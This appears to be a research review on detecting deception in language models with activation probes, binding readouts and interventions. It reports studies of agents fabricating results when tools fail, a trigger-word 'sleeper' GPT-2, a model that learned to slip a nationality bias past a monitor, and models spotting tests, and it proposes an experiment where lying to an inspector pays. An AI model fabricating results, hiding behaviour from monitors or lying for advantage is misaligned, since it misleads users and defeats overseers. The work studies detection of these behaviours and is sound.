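A probe that works on one kind of lie may fail on another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) follows up an earlier set of tests, Liars' Bench, by varying the lies that probes learn from. Seven types of probe were trained on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of conversations containing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested on four very different kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table shows the AUROC of a standard linear probe at two depths in the model and, as a ceiling, the AUROC of probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie.

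| What the model lies about | One-fifth of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

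The ceiling shows that honest and deceptive responses differ internally within each set, but the difference the standard probe learned didn't carry over. More complicated probes helped only in some cases. The best type of lie to train on also changed with the test and the layer. At the earlier layer, for instance, training on omissions worked best for denials of hazardous knowledge, and training on fabrications worked best for the multiple-choice questions. Training on a mixture of all three types was never best. The researchers ran no significance tests, so small differences between the types may be due to chance.

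The score of 0.13 is far below what guessing would produce. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a fabrication and a denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. The results on truth and obedience suggest that the probe may instead have learned to detect obedience. It would then rate a model's denial that it knows how to do something dangerous as honest, because that denial is what safety training was designed to produce.

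A lie detector's accuracy can depend on why a model lies as well as on what the lie says. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) had an overall AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the lies in the test followed an instruction to deceive. The detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on those, but between 0.53 and 0.72 on lies the models told without such an instruction. Only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive responses were spontaneous, so the low scores on them barely affected its overall figure.

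### Agents before a deceptive act

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied spontaneous deception in agents. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't properly complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The agent could admit this or invent a result to hide it. For each run, the researchers found the first step that revealed which it would do, and averaged the activations from all the steps before it. They trained a detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500, half of them deceptive.

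The detector's AUROC was 0.894, and it was 0.904 when the researchers left out the last seven steps before the revealing one. Only runs with at least eight earlier steps have any left after that cut, so the two figures may not cover the same runs. The signal built up as the agent worked. Detectors given only the first step of a run were at chance, averaging 0.512, and the average rose to 0.800 by the tenth step.

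The researchers also steered the runs that the detector flagged by adding the average difference between honest and deceptive activations. Steering turned 121 of the 216 runs that would have been deceptive into honest ones, and 35 of the 48 that would have been honest anyway stayed honest. This is better evidence than prediction alone that the direction affects what the agent does.

It is less clear that the detector detects deception. At that stage the agent hasn't yet made the false claim, so there is no contradiction between belief and statement to find. The activations could reflect a tendency to keep trying workarounds when it should stop. Li and colleagues labelled the runs by behaviour and say that the signal isn't direct evidence of deceptive intent.

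*AgentDecept* (2026) shows even more clearly that predicting deceptive behaviour doesn't require access to the deceiver's beliefs. Its probes read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of what another model, Gemini, had done. They detected runs containing falsified work with an AUROC of 0.979. The information must have been in the records, since the probes had no access to Gemini's internal states. The high AUROC overstates their practical value. They caught 57% of the falsified runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 19% when it allowed them on 1%.

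### A control model that doesn't know the truth

To show that a detector finds lies and not just errors, researchers need wrong answers from a model that hasn't learned the right ones. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained two versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to make this comparison. The "sleeper" learned to answer factual questions wrongly when the prompt contained a trigger word and correctly otherwise. The "naive liar" learned only the wrong answers. If the two models' activations differ when both give the same wrong answer, wrongness alone can't explain the difference.

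Nyoma compared them by residual rank, which measures how much of the variation in a set of activations lies outside its eight strongest directions. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$ are the strengths of the directions in order,

$$\mathrm{RR} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

| Model | Sleeper, right answer | Sleeper, wrong answer | Naive liar, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
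| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

The sleeper's rank was more than twice the naive liar's, and Nyoma attributes this to a conflict between the answer and what the sleeper knows. A simpler explanation is that only the sleeper's wrong answers came with a trigger word in the prompt. Ten tokens can have at most ten directions, and at most two of those count towards residual rank. If a trigger word adds three tokens, that limit rises to five. With short questions, this could account for much of the difference, and it would also explain why the two columns without a trigger are nearly the same. Nyoma matched prompt lengths in later tests, and the difference between lies and honest answers survived in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but those tests didn't include the naive liar.

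The control has other weaknesses. The two versions of GPT-2 have only 117 million and 345 million parameters, and the experiment used 25 facts for training and 20 for testing. Training a model on wrong answers doesn't guarantee that it forgets the right ones. The sleeper may also have learned a fixed response to the trigger, with no aim of misleading anyone.

In larger models, Nyoma compared lies with honest answers to the same questions. Residual rank was higher for the lie in every pair, including when the model made up its own lie in a bluffing game. A linear probe trained on lies about geography also detected lies about science and history perfectly. But all the lies in that probe's training and test data used the same role-play template, and the honest answers didn't, so the probe could have been detecting the template rather than the lie. A related method had an average AUROC of 0.82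 when both the template and the model family changed.

A control for wrongness is still a good idea, and bindings offer a way to build one without training a second model. Swapping two people's tags, as Feng and Steinhardt did, makes a model give the wrong job. A researcher could compare these errors with the same wrong answers from an unedited model that has read the same passage but has a reason to mislead. Only the unedited model would still have the right binding.

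### What a binding readout adds

When a model says that Laura is a nurse, a deception probe might give the answer a score of 0.8, but a reviewer can't learn from that score what the model got wrong or concealed. A propositional probe outputs WorksAs(Laura, physicist), which the reviewer can compare with both the answer and the passage the model read. Researchers can also take the labels from the passage, so they can train and test the probe without collecting any lies.

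Reading the passage's own tokens also avoids the problem in Jayabahu's game. When the model processes "physicist", nobody has asked about Laura yet, so there is no expected answer for the probe to pick up instead of the truth. A binding probe at the last token could still pick up the expected answer, because it reads the model's state after the question.

But a binding readout has a much narrower range. It can't check a claim about what the model knows or can do unless the input contains that information. It also can't catch a model that misleads by omission, because there is no false statement to compare with the readout.

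The binding also doesn't show intent, because it would be WorksAs(Laura, physicist) whether the model called Laura a nurse by mistake or to mislead the user.

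## From a correct internal binding to a verdict of misreport

Suppose a probe reads WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from a model's activations, but the model says that Laura is a nurse. It is tempting to conclude that the model had the right job and said something else. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The probe reads the binding that the model formed.
2. That binding reached the computation that produced the answer.
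3. The answer contradicts the binding.
4. Nothing innocent explains the contradiction.
5. So the model misreports.

Only the first three premises are needed to establish a misreport, because a misreport can be an honest mistake. The fourth matters because people who conclude that a model misreported usually take this as a sign of dishonesty.

### Reading the binding or reading the prompt

The passage itself states that Laura is a physicist, so a trained probe might recover her job from the activations whatever the model made of it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) connects this worry to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which says that processing can lose information but never add any. If *S* is the passage, *H* the activations the model computes from it and *V* Laura's job, then

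$$I(V;H) \le I(V;S)$$

The two sides are equal if the passage can be reconstructed from the activations. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that, under mild conditions, activations therefore contain exactly as much information about any task as the original sentence. A powerful enough probe could then recover Laura's job from the activations even if the model had bound nothing.

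It therefore matters how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from information in the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word had a random label that a probe could only memorise. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

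A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe could rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched in. Earlier activations succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 of their main probes still beat this control. For bindings, the likely shortcut is order of mention, which researchers can test with passages that list the jobs in a different order from the people.

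Control tasks are less useful against a probe that works out the pairing itself. Binding experiments already prevent memorisation by pairing names and jobs at random, but a probe that sees the whole passage could still learn to match each name with the next job. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with a classifier that sees only features of the prompt, such as its length and keywords, and counts only how far the probes outperform it. That comparison can't help here, because a simple rule applied to the text gets every pairing right, so no probe can outperform it.

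Changing the question is a better control. When Ravulapalli and colleagues did this in their separate implementation, the probe gave the new entity's obligation 73% to 87% of the time and the old one's 10% to 13%. The probe was linear and received only the last token, so it couldn't have looked up the new entity in the list, and the model must have done so.

Simple training data also limit what a probe can learn. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* derives its word directions only from templates, so its probes can't have learned how a story or a Spanish translation expresses who does what.

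Comparing layers can also help show whether a probe is reading an answer from the model or computing it itself. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as "327+471" and trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct total. In the last layers, several kinds of probe were over 90% accurate on a set in which about half the model's answers were wrong. At layer 5, probes could read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy but couldn't reliably predict the total, which suggests that the probes weren't doing the addition themselves. This is only moderate evidence, since 560 training examples may be too few for a probe to learn addition. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result. Similarly, a probe should be able to read names and jobs in early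 layers but their pairing only after the model has bound them.

The most direct control is to change the binding and check whether the probe's output changes too. If a researcher swapped the two jobs' tags and the probe still gave "physicist" for Laura, the probe would be reading the passage rather than the binding the model uses.

### When patching misleads

Interventions can also mislead, particularly when a researcher searches for a small part of the activations that changes the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem using a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives. For an input *x*, the hidden units are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0, so only the third unit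 passes *x* to the output.

Suppose the network receives 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run that received 5.

| What the researcher copies | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Only the direction (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

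Copying the first two units leaves the output unchanged, as it should. But copying only the direction (1, 1, 0), which weights them equally, changes the output to 5, as if that direction carried the signal. This happens because the patch turns a difference in the first unit into activity in the second, which is never active in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands something over, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Copying all the hidden activations of one feed-forward block increased the preference by 8%. Copying a single learned direction in that block reduced the preference by 47%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. In the residual stream,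 a learned direction kept most of its effect after the same correction. Binding tags are also in the residual stream, so this illusion is less of a concern for them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

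Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of copying part of an activation with the effect of copying all of it, which doesn't require settling this dispute. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the answer in the opposite direction. In the table, the two directions change the output by +4 and −4, and copying both units changes it by 0.

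Tanyel and Ayvaz learned a single direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B using an objective that rewards larger effects. That direction moved the model's answer about a film review three times as far as copying the whole activation did. When they changed the objective to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

This problem affects some binding experiments more than others. Feng and Steinhardt estimated their tag differences by averaging activations, without selecting for an effect on the answer, so training can't have inflated their results. But the second-derivative method chooses directions by their effect. A fair reference for it would be the effect of copying all the activations at "nurse" from a passage in which Greg and his job come second, which keeps the word but changes the tag.

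### Whether the binding reached the answer

A probe can pass all these controls and still read a copy of the binding that the model doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode properties of sentences even when their task doesn't require those properties. Bogdan and Lindsey also found copies of one character's traits at the next character's tokens, and for many questions the model doesn't use those copies.

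*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes erasing the information that a probe can read and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. The method trains a linear classifier, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this with new classifiers. But erasing can also do unrelated damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), removing random directions hurt performance more than this method did in two of three cases, so the researchers couldn't attribute the damage to the missing information. Mean Projection and LEACE, which are more precise, avoided the problem.

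Erasing is harder to interpret when the answer is false. A model told to give a wrong job has to avoid "physicist", so erasing Laura's job should change its answers. But a model with a reason to pass Laura off as a nurse could say "nurse" whatever her real job was. Erasing "physicist" would then leave the answer unchanged, as it would if the model had retrieved Greg's job by mistake. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to remove the reason and see whether the model gives the right job.

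There is some evidence that later layers are still sensitive to the right binding when the model answers wrongly. Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how strongly the output responds to small changes along the binding direction, and the response was no weaker on wrong answers than on right ones. The right binding may therefore have influenced the output but been outweighed by a competing one, which would be a retrieval failure.

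### Contradictions and innocent explanations

Whether an answer contradicts a binding can depend on what else the text says. After a swap like the one in Oh and Demberg's experiments, a probe's output for the original sentences would seem to contradict a correct answer. A binding can also reflect someone else's claim, such as the brother's statement that Laura is a nurse. It may not be simple to identify the speaker. When a user and a model took turns describing characters, Bogdan and Lindsey found no fixed slot for the user or the model. Instead, one slot held earlier characters described by the current speaker.

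A real contradiction between a model's internal binding and its answer does not prove deception. The user may have asked for the opposite of the true answer, or a bias may have changed the answer without any aim of misleading. Training can also produce misleading habits. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. This could have been a plan to conceal the bias or a habit that earned rewards.

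It is difficult to rule out role-play with a truth probe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. It tested false statements that people of an earlier era believed. The direction that separated these statements from other falsehoods was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so a model could represent what its character would endorse separately from what is true. Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes confuse truth with likelihood or with a character's beliefs, and several earlier probes did poorly on both tests.

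### How often the verdict would be right

If misreports are rare, most accusations based on a good probe can still be false. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 wrong answers are misreports, and that the probe finds the right binding in 95% of those 20 and in 29% of the other 980. The 29% is the median for wrong answers in Ravulapalli and colleagues' eight-pair task, where nothing gave the models a reason to mislead. Calling every wrong answer with a right binding a misreport would then produce 19 correct accusations and about 284 false ones.

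| | Misreports | Other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Probe finds the right binding | 19 | 284 | 303 |

Only 19 of the 303 flagged answers, or about 6%, are misreports. Finding the correct binding multiplies the odds of a misreport by 0.95/0.29, or about 3.3, but those odds start at only 1 to 49. If 200 of the 1,000 wrong answers were misreports, 45% of the flagged answers would be misreports.

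The share of flags that are misreports also depends on how often the probe finds the right binding when the model makes an ordinary error. In OPT-1.3B, the probe found the right binding in 65% of wrong answers. At that rate, only 3% of flags would be misreports. A probe that reads bindings better could therefore make the verdict less reliable, if most of the additional right bindings it finds come from ordinary errors.

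Adding a second test can help more than improving the probe. Suppose that removing the model's reason to mislead corrects 90% of the flagged misreports but only 5% of the other flagged errors. About 17 misreports and 14 other errors would then change, so 55% of the changed answers would be misreports.

### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could separate the kinds of error by varying how hard a passage is to bind and whether the model has a reason to misreport it. Bogdan and Lindsey's sentences provide a way to vary the difficulty. The easy version uses separate sentences such as "Alice prepares food.", and the hard version states the same facts in one sentence, "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food."

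After the passage, the model learns that its task is to get a kitchen approved by an inspector who can't see the passage. The inspector asks, "Does Bob prepare the food?" In the version with a reason to misreport, only Bob has a food safety certificate, so a false "yes" would get the kitchen approved. In the other version, Alice has one too, so a truthful "no" would also get it approved. Nobody tells the model to lie in either version. The details about the task and certificates come after the passage, so they can't alter the tags there. For half the questions, the useful false answer should be "no", so that a general tendency to answer "yes" isn't mistaken for misreporting.

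Probes would read the bindings in the passage and at the last token before the answer. The propositional probes would need extending first, because they don't distinguish preparing food from consuming it. For a given kind of error, the readings should be the same in all four conditions, but the error should be more common in some than in others.

| Error | Reading in passage | Reading at last token | Easy, no reason | Hard, no reason | Easy, reason | Hard, reason |
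|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Wrong or unclear | Wrong or unclear | Rare | Common | Rare | Common |
| Retrieval failure | Right | Wrong binding dominates | Rare | Common | Rare | Common |
| Misreport | Right | Right | Rare | Rare | Common | Less common |

Misreports should be less common in the last condition because the model can only contradict a binding that it has retrieved. This gives a prediction about numbers. Let *p* be the share of passages for which the model retrieves the right binding, *q* the chance of a false answer when it doesn't, and *m* the chance that a reason makes it contradict a binding it has retrieved. If we ignore slips, the rates of false answers are

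$$F_{\text{no reason}} = (1-p)\,q, \qquad F_{\text{reason}} = (1-p)\,q + p\,m$$

Suppose, for example, that *q* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.3. If *p* is 0.96 for easy passages, the reason raises false answers from 2% to 31%, an increase of 29 percentage points. If *p* is 0.5 for hard passages, it raises them from 25% to 40%, an increase of 15 points. If the increase were as large for hard passages as for easy ones, the reason would probably also be influencing guesses. A model that guesses whatever suits its task may be careless with the truth, but it isn't contradicting a binding it retrieved.

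Interventions would then test the labels. Correcting the tags in the passage should fix misperceptions, and putting the right tag at the last token should fix retrieval failures, but neither should fix misreports. The edit at the last token must change only the tag, since adding the object itself would nearly supply the answer. Researchers should compare both edits with random changes of the same size and with copying whole activations. Runs with swapped tags would control for the answer being wrong.

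Researchers could intervene on the reason by telling the model that the inspector already has a rota showing who prepares the food. A false "yes" would then achieve nothing, so a model that had been trying to mislead the inspector should stop. Smith and colleagues recommend using closely related scenarios like these to distinguish strategic deception from a learned response. False answers that persist through every intervention would most likely be habits or mistakes in comparing the binding with the question.

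### What existing studies cover

The following studies cover parts of this design, but none combined hard binding with a reason to misreport. Ravulapalli and colleagues studied hard binding without a reason to misreport, using probes and steering. Bogdan and Lindsey compared the easy and hard sentences but recorded only the answers. The tests of propositional probes used easy passages with an instruction or training to answer falsely, which is different from a reason to mislead. Jayabahu's game gave a model a reason to lie but nothing to bind.

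Repeating the experiment on the most capable models available would require access to their activations and new probes for each model. It would also require harder passages, because some closed models already handle the shared-object sentences, perhaps with a mechanism that existing probes don't read. Errors would also be rarer. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on 2.1% of Ravulapalli and colleagues' passages, and at that rate, collecting 100 errors would take about 4,800 passages.

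A capable model may also recognise that the kitchen scenario is a test. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether prompts from MASK, a set of honesty tests, looked like real use. The larger and newer models generally judged most of them unrealistic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. If a model thinks the inspector is fictional, a false answer isn't good evidence that it would mislead a real inspector.

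Frontier models also often write out their reasoning before answering. A model might then state the binding in words, correctly or not, and take its answer from that statement instead of the passage. Researchers would have to read and edit the bindings in the reasoning as well.
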